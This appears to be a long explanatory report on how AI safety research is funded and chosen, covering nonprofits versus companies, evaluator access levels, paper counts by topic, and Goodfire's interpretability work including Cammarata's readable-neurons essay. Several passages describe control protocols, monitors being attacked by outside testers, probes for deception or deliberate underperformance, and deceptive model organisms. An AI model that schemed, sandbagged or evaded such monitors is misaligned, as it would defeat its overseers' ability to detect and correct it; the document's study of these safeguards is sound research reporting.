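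Some awards are much larger than these averages. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation founded in 2022, raised more than $30 million from several funders. METR received commitments of about $71 million in 2026, and LawZero's government money could exceed everything Goodfire has raised. Nonprofits usually need a strong reputation or a famous scientist before they can raise this much, whereas Goodfire raised its $50 million less than a year after it was founded.

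Some rich donors also fund both kinds of organisation. Tallinn funds nonprofits through SFF, and his investment firm, Metaplanet, co-led Sequent's round. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife, Wendy, and personally invested in Goodfire's $150 million round. A founder's choice between a nonprofit and a company may therefore determine how such a donor can help and whether the donor expects the money back.

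### Luthien's change of legal form

Luthien, the small organisation that makes tools for overseeing coding agents, began as a nonprofit and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) partly to satisfy a funder. It had won a place in the January to April 2026 programme at Seldon Lab, a start-up accelerator in San Francisco. Accelerators give new companies money, advice and introductions for a few months, usually in exchange for shares. Nobody can own shares in a nonprofit, so Seldon required Luthien to have a for-profit company. Luthien also made the change because grants were slow and the wait for a tax ruling was long.

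Luthien's founders set up a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) as their main operating company. Their earlier supporters had given money to a nonprofit, so Luthien contacted each one to decide what to do with their grant. The nonprofit had no inventions to transfer, because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the PBC when they incorporated it. Apollo did have intellectual property to transfer when it converted. It hired an outside firm to value the property, and the new company paid the old nonprofit the market price. Without such a payment, private shareholders could end up owning research that donors had paid for.

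Luthien's founders hold shares with seven times the normal votes, which should keep them in control through the early funding rounds. The company's charter also provides for an outside guardian of its mission to elect a director, but Luthien has put off that appointment and set no deadline for it.

By converting to a for-profit company, Luthien probably gained more from later access to investors than from Seldon's money. Seldon invests up to $500,000 per team, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, which isn't much more than SFF's average grant. Manifund could have paid faster, but its average grant is about a twentieth of that amount. In April 2026 Luthien pitched to possible backers at Seldon's demo day. A nonprofit could have asked for donations there, but it would have had no shares to offer.

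### Accelerators and incubators

Seldon concentrates on AI security and assurance, which means checking that systems behave as promised. Its first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. According to Seldon Lab, these teams together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. Co-founder Esben Kran said Seldon had led to at least $565,000 of direct investment that the companies wouldn't otherwise have received. That figure is a better measure of Seldon's contribution than the $10 million, though it is Kran's own estimate.

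Seldon's own funding mixes charity and investment. It raised money for the second batch through Manifund using a SAFE, under which an investor pays now and receives shares later. Any profit goes back to the funder's Manifund balance. SFF also gave Seldon $53,000 without taking shares, so a PBC can still receive grants. Seldon told funders that some of its companies might drift away from safety-critical problems, in which case funders would still get competent teams building related tools, but with less impact.

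The venture firm Fifty Years (50Y) runs a free programme called 5050 for scientists and engineers, with a track for AI safety. The 2025 track lasted 13 weeks and helped participants decide whether they wanted to be founders. They needed no business idea and could keep their job or continue a PhD, and 50Y took no shares. By then, 340 people had gone through 5050 in all fields, and its alumni had started 78 companies. Although participants are free to decide against founding a company, the workshops teach them to build start-ups, and a venture firm benefits if more people start companies.

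Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organisations, accepts founders of both nonprofits and companies. One of the eleven organisations it presented to funders was a public benefit corporation whose founder, Jacques Thibodeau, had worked on interpretability. Its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* invites funders to join separate groups, a circle for nonprofits if they can donate at least $15,000 a year and a network for companies if they can invest at least $20,000 a year. The donors' circle sees three to six proposals per round and typically gives an organisation $50,000 to $300,000 to get started. Founders can therefore compare the two routes before they choose, whereas Luthien had to fit the rules of a programme it had already joined.

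### Total funding

No one publishes a reliable total for AI safety funding. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates it at $700 million to $1.25 billion for 2025, including frontier labs' spending on their own research. The estimate is rough, and its figure for philanthropy, $150–250 million, is less than half the *Bulletin*'s count. The table uses the *Bulletin* for philanthropy, New Market Pitch's counts for venture capital and EA Crux for the rest.

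| Source | Latest estimate | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | about $550 million in 2025; $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | Some money appears twice, as when one funder gives through another |
| Governments | $100–200 million in 2025 | Rough, and includes some military work |
| Universities' dedicated safety work | $50–100 million in 2025 | May overlap with grants from the other sources |
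| Frontier labs' own research | $400–700 million in 2025 | Very rough; it depends on what counts as safety research |
| Venture capital | $626 million in 2025; $439 million in 2026 up to May | Broad definition; companies spend the money over several years |

Without venture capital, the 2025 figures add up to between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion. Coefficient accounted for nearly three quarters of the philanthropy. The forecast for 2026 is less certain than the count for 2025. For example, the *Bulletin* got its $350 million forecast for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, by doubling Longview's giving in the first half of the year. The forecast also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's grants count as philanthropy even though its wealth depends on a frontier lab.

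*A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes and research programmes. Philanthropy was probably ahead again by 2025. The government programmes the paper lists total about $340 million over several years, and philanthropists gave more than that in 2025 alone.

The dataset also contains $268 million of venture capital. About $178 million of it went to three security firms, Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, and the other $90 million went to Goodfire and Gray Swan. The dataset leaves out Goodfire's seed and 2026 rounds, which would bring the total for Goodfire and Gray Swan to $247 million.

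Venture capital matters most in interpretability. *A Genealogy* lists only about $1 million of grants specifically for interpretability. That total is certainly too low, since the NSF's grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric alone was $9 million, and large general grants also pay for interpretability. Still, Goodfire has raised about twenty times as much as the listed grants and the NSF grant combined.

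## Who decides what gets studied?

Few funders choose individual experiments. In a university, a professor or doctoral student usually chooses them. In a frontier lab, research managers choose them, and their leaders also have models to release. In a safety company, the founders choose them, and they need customers. All of these researchers, managers and founders are limited to topics for which they can get the models, computing power and staff.

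### How a topic gets chosen

A professor sets a research group's general direction, and students look for projects within it, preferably ones that can become a paper. Grant calls narrow the choice by listing the topics a funder will pay for, but safety donors have less influence here than one might expect. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 study of papers at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019, found roughly 2,300 safety papers, of which only about 600 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and no other philanthropic funder appeared in more than 10. The share of safety papers with a confirmed link fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some links, but most of the field's growth at these conferences seems to come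 from people outside the established safety organisations.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that the need to publish favours problems where researchers can expect quick progress. A researcher can show in a single conversation that a jailbreak works, but finding out whether people lose skills by relying on a chatbot could take months of observation. Chalkidis and Søgaard did a keyword search of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on risks to users' thinking and mental health. Students may also choose interpretability because it teaches skills that any company training models will pay for.

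*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies three commercial reasons for a frontier lab to take up a safety topic: the work may improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, does well on all three. It began as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use. Companies have weaker commercial reasons to build "model organisms", small models that researchers make deceptive so they can study deception. This work may alarm the public and give regulators evidence for new rules, and it could make the company look negligent if one of its products later fails in the way its researchers had demonstrated.

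Commercial reasons don't explain everything a lab does. Delaney and colleagues found 12 interpretability papers from Anthropic, more than from the other two labs combined, and suggest that this may have more to do with Anthropic's values and history than with incentives that all labs share.

Labs also make public commitments that create work for their researchers. Their safety frameworks name the dangers they will test for, mainly biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) points out that these frameworks determine which evaluations get built. But a lab can rewrite its own framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach certain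 danger thresholds. A research team whose main job is to measure such a threshold has less protection once the lab no longer has to act when a model crosses it.

In a safety company, founders choose the problem, customers bring models and complaints, and investors decide whether the company has the money to continue. Goodfire's announcements show how these influences combine. In January 2025 it released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's open Llama models for anyone to use. It announced a materials science partnership with Radical AI in July and a collaboration on genomic medicine in September. In October it opened a fellowship programme for interpretability research, and in February 2026 its engineers explained how to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model. A materials science partner probably didn't ask for the last of these, but it makes Goodfire's tools useful to customers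 with very large models. Founders can therefore pursue a topic no customer has requested, as long as it also improves something they sell.

Founders of commercial AI safety companies answer to investors, so they have a harder time justifying research that doesn't improve their products. A doctoral student can spend three years on a question with no commercial use and still get a degree.

### Access to models and data

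Many topics are closed to researchers who can't see a model's activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What this lets them study | Time |
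|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions; read the model's written reasoning; try versions without safety training; switch safety filters on and off | Obvious weaknesses, jailbreaks, basic capabilities | At least 20 working days |
| AL2, grey-box | All of the above; train the model on their own data; see how likely it considered each possible next word | Hidden abilities that further training brings out; more precise measurements from fewer samples | At least 20 working days |
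| AL3, white-box | All of the above; read and change activations; train the model towards a goal of their own design | Internal signs of deception or deliberate underperformance; attacks on the model's internal activity | More than 20 working days |

Higher levels also give evaluators more information. At AL1 they learn which risky topics the training data covered, and at AL3 they get a detailed breakdown of the data and the lab's full internal test reports.

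The levels help explain why safety companies specialise as they do. Apollo's tests for scheming can work at AL1, because a tester can put a model in a tempting situation and read what it writes, but Goodfire's probes need AL3. When Charnock and colleagues proposed the levels, they had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. Even black-box testing was often rushed. Apollo and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's pilot with Goodfire in November 2026 may be an early exception to the lack of white-box access, depending on its terms.

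Labs have reasons to be careful about how much access they give evaluators. An evaluator who sees the probability of each possible next word can work out details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who review several companies' models could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This second risk applies directly to Apollo and Gray Swan, which work with competing labs. Charnock and colleagues think that labs could manage most of these risks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and separate teams, and that labs could already provide AL2.

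University researchers get around the problem by using open models, whose weights they can download. This gives them white-box access for as long as they like, but they can't be sure that a finding also holds for GPT or Claude. Frontier lab researchers can check this directly.

Access to records of real use is just as uneven. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that only the labs have their users' conversations, safety incident reports and internal test results. Academics rely on news reports and a few collections of old chats. Safety companies are in between, since their customers' agents produce records that academics would rarely see. A company like Apollo could therefore study failures in ordinary use better than most universities, though its customers may not want the results published.

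### Computing power and pay

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues described frontier models as ones that needed tens of millions of dollars of computing to train. The average Schmidt Sciences grant in 2025, about $370,000, would cover less than 4% of a $10 million training run, even if all of it went to computing. So a university group can't repeat a frontier lab's training with one change to see what difference it makes. Goodfire could afford a $10 million run, but that single experiment would use a fifteenth of its $150 million funding round.

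Interpretability research suits smaller budgets. Delaney and colleagues observe that researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models, and that the results make good academic papers. Training probes on an open model takes especially little computing power. Studying how deception develops during a frontier model's training requires access to that model and far more computing power.

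Pay affects what gets studied by drawing researchers from one type of employer to another. Chalkidis and Søgaard list "exorbitant compensation" among the ways industry has drawn AI researchers out of universities, along with money and computing power. In their view, academia now largely follows industry, checking and refining what companies have built. A safety company can't easily match a frontier lab's salaries, but it can offer shares that might become valuable, which universities and nonprofits can't. It may also offer a researcher more say over the agenda than a large lab would.

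Researchers without frontier models could in principle work with people who have them. But *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), an analysis of AI preprints, found that papers with both academic and industry authors appeared at about 23–37% of the rate expected from random mixing. Safety research may be more collaborative than this suggests. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had at least one author on 107, so its staff helped with 65 papers that someone else led. A student on one of those projects had a mentor who knew which questions mattered inside a lab, so these collaborations spread knowledge and probably the lab's priorities too.

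### Which topics get the most papers

Several groups have counted safety papers by topic, but none has published a separate count for safety companies. Delaney and colleagues' study, now mainly of historical value, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found the papers on the companies' websites and by searching for preprints whose first author worked at one of the three. They then assigned each paper to one topic based on its title and abstract.

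Two counts from 2026 cover conferences instead, and both used a language model to read titles and abstracts. Silva found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 2,328 among 55,794 from three conferences between 2019 and 2026. Both show rapid growth. In the three-conference count, safety rose from 0.3% of papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure predates that year's NeurIPS.

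| Topic | Three frontier labs, 2022–24 (Delaney and colleagues) | Ten conferences, 2020–25 (Silva) | Three conferences, 2019–26 (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and other alignment training | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% | 28% |
| Red-teaming and robustness to attack | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
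| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Control means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned, for example by having a trusted model check the code that system writes for hidden flaws. The categories don't match exactly. In particular, the labs' 11% includes tests of whether a model would choose to cause harm as well as whether it could. The two conference counts also cover many of the same papers and were made with closely related language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

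The largest contrast is probably real, though. A much higher share of lab papers than of conference papers covered dangerous capabilities. Labs need to test for these capabilities to carry out their safety frameworks, and they have the models to test. Universities have no such obligation and often can't get a model before its release.

Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

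Companies mostly studied alignment and testing, which happen before release, while research on bias came largely from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords about risks in actual use, such as medical settings, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

The companies neglected some of these risks more than others. The universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had 8, so the topic was nearly three times as common in university research after adjusting for the universities' larger output. But companies studied hallucinations and coding errors about twice as often in proportion, with 24 papers to the universities' 28. Customers notice at once when a model invents a fact or writes broken code, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't the company's customers.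 If safety companies have the same incentive, they will be better at finding errors that bother their buyers than at finding harm to everyone else.

### What counts as neglected

Each study measures neglect against its own list of important topics. Delaney and colleagues, who worried about large-scale accidents and misuse, identified three topics that labs had little reason to take up. These were model organisms, the safety of interacting AI systems, and "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI safer than today's neural networks. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, blame is hard to assign, so no single company gains much by preventing it. Safety by design would take many years and might produce weaker models. Delaney and colleagues warned that these areas might progress slowly without money or work from governments, philanthropists, academics or civil society.

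They were more hopeful about control. They found no papers on it from the labs, but expected labs to take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked. By October 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents and letting METR and Redwood Research attack the monitor. This fits the prediction and shows how quickly a count of papers goes out of date.

Strauss and colleagues think research has moved too far towards speculative dangers. They partly blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own product. They also blame a philosophy of existential risk in which the model itself is the main danger. Silva also criticises that philosophy but finds very little published work on the catastrophes its proponents warn about. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's sample, or 1.3%, are about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological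 risk. Silva's main concern is harm to Black people. No safety paper in the sample names this as its subject, and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups at all.

These complaints can both be right. Most safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training or attacks on models. Researchers may do such work to prepare for a future catastrophe or as ordinary engineering, and an abstract often won't show which. Strauss and colleagues see a concern with existential risk behind much of it, while Silva counts only the 28 papers directly about a specific extreme danger. The count depends heavily on which papers are included. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the same four topics add up to 101 papers, or 4.3%, more than three times Silva's share.

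The counts miss much of what safety companies do. Strauss and colleagues included only five large companies, and Delaney and colleagues only three. A lot of safety research appears in blog posts, reports and preprints that never go through a conference, so conference counts leave it out. No count includes unpublished work, which Delaney and colleagues expect to be most common in robustness research, because a published defence can help attackers.

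Goodfire, Apollo and Gray Swan all sell some form of monitoring, the subject of only 53 of the 2,328 papers in the three-conference count. Safety companies may therefore already be filling one of the gaps in academic research, although most customers want to detect deleted files and leaked data rather than a model trying to escape human control.

### One technique in three settings

Researchers in different settings can use much the same technique, such as probes, to ask different questions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether a model's activations contain the right answer even when its text doesn't. They wanted a method that needed no labelled examples, since people can't supply correct answers to questions that are too hard for them.

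They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and trained a probe to give each a probability of being true, *p* and *q*. Exactly one of the statements is true, so they looked for a probe that made this quantity as small as possible:

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 50% every time. Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten public sets of questions, and found that on average it was about 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar showed that the method could pick up some other prominent feature of the text instead of what the model knew. A rival institution could find this flaw because the Berkeley group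 had used public data and published its method.

Google DeepMind later put probes into the public version of Gemini. The research that led to this is described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which János Kramár and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect people who wanted Gemini's help with cyberattacks. Because they knew what they were looking for, they could train on labelled examples. But real users' prompts differ from those in a test set, and probes that worked on short prompts did badly on very long ones. The team designed new versions and tested them on long conversations, known jailbreaks and attackers who adapted to the defence. They judged the probes by how many errors they made in these tests and how much they cost to run. The best results came from pairing a cheap probe with a language model that did a second check.

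Goodfire's test of its monitor on Baseten addresses a buyer's question, whether a business can check every session its agents run for less than it would pay to have a language model do it. Goodfire ran the monitor on agent sessions and reported the share of bad sessions it caught, the share of safe ones it flagged, and the cost of checking them all. Customers can use these numbers to decide whether to buy the monitor. The numbers don't establish whether its probe has found anything like an intention to deceive, but customers who only want to stop bad sessions don't need to know that.

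A good result in one of these settings is weak evidence about the others. An accuracy of 80% on yes-or-no questions would be respectable in a paper about hidden knowledge, but far too low for a monitor that looks for rare sabotage. A monitor that reliably catches requests for help with hacking may still miss a model that is lying.

Google DeepMind could collect examples of people asking for help with cyberattacks, and Goodfire can collect sessions in which an agent misbehaved. Nobody has comparable examples from a highly capable model that was really scheming, so researchers have to build artificial ones or find a method that doesn't need any, as the Berkeley group tried to do. A university can reward that kind of work even if the method fails. A safety company is more likely to take it on if its founders care about the problem and the attempt also improves a monitor it can sell now.

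## What has commercial interpretability research found?

Goodfire's research page listed 36 items from September 2024 to June 2026. Goodfire labelled 20 of them fundamental and 15 applied, so its investors have paid for a lot of research without an obvious buyer. The topics range from how language models memorise text to the search for new materials, but much of the research concerns which parts of a network a person should try to read. Goodfire built its first product on sparse autoencoders, but in October 2026 one of its researchers, Nick Cammarata, argued that a network's neurons are mostly readable without them.

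### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a language model takes the activations *h* at its layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. In the simplest version, that number is

*a* = max(0, *w·h* + *b*)

so the neuron stays at zero unless the text matches its weights well enough. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a researcher could read a model by making a list. Many neurons don't look like that. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

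The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs far more concepts than it has neurons. The hypothesis is that training therefore gives each concept a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the reading along each of the other two directions is −0.5, which becomes zero in a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs. When the second and third are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Spaces with more dimensions make this easier, since two random directions in 5,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1.4%.

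*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, although many researchers treat the two as the same thing. Suppose one concept raises the activations of two neurons equally, while another raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts' directions are at right angles and don't interfere, so a researcher could separate them just by looking along the diagonals.

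A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It turns the activations *h* into a much longer list of features *f* and then rebuilds *h* from them as closely as it can:

*f* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

The first part penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features at once. A large *λ* gives a few clean features that miss some of what the model computes, while a small *λ* gives an accurate copy that may be nearly as tangled as the original.

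Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes early work from September 2024 on Meta's open model Llama-3-8B. Goodfire tried several sets of training text and chose a collection of a million chatbot conversations, which gave the most useful features for chat. An automated system then labeled each feature. Steering the model with these features changed its answers in meaningful ways with little damage to its general performance.

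In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude Sonnet and confirmed that features were easier to interpret than single neurons, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*. Excitement about the method later faded. Different teams got different features from the same model, according to a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might also fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Using features to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods. Researchers also found that sparse autoencoders could score well on networks with random weights, so a good score didn't prove that a feature reflected anything the network had learned.

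### What Goodfire found in scientific models

In biology, researchers can compare a model's features with genes that biologists have already mapped. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, learned to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence by training on about 9 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Its training data didn't mark where genes begin or what they do. In February 2025 Goodfire published its work with Arc on the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and compared where each feature fired with biologists' maps of the same genomes. Some features matched the boundaries of the coding parts of genes, and others matched shapes that parts of proteins fold into. One fired on viral DNA inserted in bacterial genomes. Outsiders can check these matches because Arc released the model and the maps are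 public.

In August 2025 Pearce and colleagues at Goodfire asked whether Evo 2 had also learned how species are related. They averaged the model's activations over stretches of each species' genome to get one point per species, then compared the distances between points with distances on the evolutionary tree. The points lay on a curved surface, and species close together along that surface tended to be close relatives. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes the entire tree of life as lying on a "complex manifold", where "manifold" is the mathematical term for such a surface.

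Standard sparse autoencoders represent curved surfaces poorly because they treat each concept as one direction that is more or less active. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A sparse autoencoder might split the circle into seven separate features and lose the fact that Monday comes after Sunday. Goodfire has since worked on tools that find groups of related dimensions. According to The Cognitive Revolution, such a tool represents a rabbit in an image model using a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need several tools for different parts of a network.

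The new class of possible Alzheimer's markers came from Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, which reads DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood and the chemical marks on those fragments. Goodfire studied how the model distinguished samples from people with and without Alzheimer's and found that much of the signal came from the lengths of the fragments. Inside the model, this signal formed a clean curve. Laboratories can measure fragment length without a neural network, so the finding could be useful to hospitals that don't run Pleiades.

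This is a better test of interpretability than the Evo 2 features, because nobody could have found the answer in an existing map. It is also easier to get wrong, because fragment length depends partly on how a clinic collects and stores blood, and a model might learn to tell two clinics apart instead of two groups of people. Goodfire reported that a simple classifier based on fragment length also worked on a separate group of patients, which makes this less likely, but a diagnostic test would need trials in many clinics. Checking results also gets harder as their number grows. In April 2026 Goodfire published predictions with explanations for 4.2 million genetic variants, far more than anyone could test in a laboratory.

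### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

Cammarata helped create the pessimism he now argues against. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper about InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google built in 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the paper made it a standard example of polysemanticity. In 2023, at OpenAI, he started a project to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but it succeeded with very few of them.

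"Neural Networks are Already Clean", an essay published on Goodfire's website on 15 October 2026, argues that researchers, including its author, misread the early evidence for superposition, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The author calls the essay a working hypothesis and its results on language models preliminary.

He reinterpreted 4e:55 after looking again at the images that activated it and asking what one thing they had in common. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he saw a V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent studying the model. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have a V shape.

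The V shape also explains why the neuron fires for images unrelated to cats or cars, such as the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds fox faces and V-shaped flames, and reports that rounded shapes reduce the neuron's activity. The Hindustan Times, which describes the neuron as a detector of foxes and cars, notes that it doesn't respond to a snail's shell. A 30 October revision to the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

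He calls the process behind most apparent polysemanticity "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one pattern gradually picks up related patterns, then others related to those. One language neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final list might think the patterns were unrelated. Under superposition, unrelated patterns would share a neuron only because they rarely occur together.

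Much of Cammarata's method is looking for a better explanation before giving up. He tries to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns, and asks what information it lets through and what it keeps out. In one frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters. The mixture seemed arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. Translating the Bengali also suggested a connection to "pr". Other neurons respond to feelings or social situations, such as the satisfaction of finding that a bargain works better than the expensive alternative.

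He also thinks that researchers in the early 2020s had worse networks and methods to work with. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* summarises the causes he gives: design flaws in early networks that hurt learning in their deeper layers, imperfect tools for visualising neurons, and tests that could mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. Larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and AI agents can now do much of the labelling.

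If this is right, researchers can study a network's own parts without first untangling them. Each neuron they understand limits what the neurons connected to it could mean, much as one answer in a crossword helps with the next. Cammarata therefore expects that mapping a whole network and then looking for deception will be easier than searching for deception directly. He suspects that what people call deception is made up of smaller parts that a direct search would miss. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls that suggestion "highly speculative".

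### What the percentages measure

The essay became famous partly for an apparent jump from 1.7% to 90%. Those figures come from different models and different tests.

| Count | Model | What the researchers examined | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | An AI-written explanation predicted the neuron's activity well | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron had one main meaning | About 70% |
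| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | The pole had one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. The score was essentially the correlation between predicted and real activity. The 1.7% figure is the share of neurons that scored above 0.7 on the project's most generous measure. A correlation of 0.7 means the explanation accounts for about half the variation in the neuron's activity (0.7² = 0.49).

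A neuron could fail this test because it had no clear meaning, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because GPT-4 was bad at predicting activity from a good description. The 1.7% figure therefore depended on GPT-4's abilities as well as on the neurons. The 2026 counts are based instead on whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron that fires strongly on "pr" and weakly on many other things could pass the newer test and fail the older one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length, also warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

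The two GPT-2 XL counts are the closest to comparable because they cover the same model. Sampling 500 neurons adds an error of only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty comes from who judges whether a neuron has one main meaning, and how strictly. Researchers could resolve much of this by rerunning the 2023 test on the same 500 neurons with a current AI model writing the explanations. Better tools would explain the difference between the counts if the score rose to 70%, while Cammarata's looser standard would explain more of it if the score stayed low.

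Neurons in many newer models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata's 90% figure for Qwen3-32B counts each end, or pole, separately. A neuron that detected legal language at one end and cooking at the other would count as two successes, although most people would say it had two meanings. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. All these figures depend on thresholds for what counts as a main job.

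Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles. Nobody understands 2–4% of these poles, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000. Cammarata reports similar results for larger models, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, and has promised the details in a technical companion paper.

### Objections and reactions

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

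Nanda's more basic worry is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs, not counting groups of three or more. A researcher could label every neuron correctly and still miss a dangerous combination. Head Topics reports a related objection, that understanding a model requires knowing how its neurons connect into circuits.

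Cammarata can partly answer this objection, because his crossword argument is about connections, and a good map of neurons would make circuits easier to trace. But the objection is strong for safety, because dangerous behaviour might depend on the few parts that nobody has explained. A developer can use an incomplete map to make a model hallucinate less, but needs to know what the map leaves out to rule out hidden sabotage.

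It is also easy to find a common theme after seeing a list. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, unintentionally illustrates this in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay. He invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then reveals that all of them are made in Italy. A clever reader might find a link between almost any six things. An explanation is much more convincing if it also predicts new cases, as when the V shape accounts for a pool table or a string of Base64 turns out to contain "pr". Cammarata's best examples pass this kind of test. The 70% and 90% figures will be more convincing if the companion paper shows that the neurons behind them also pass it.

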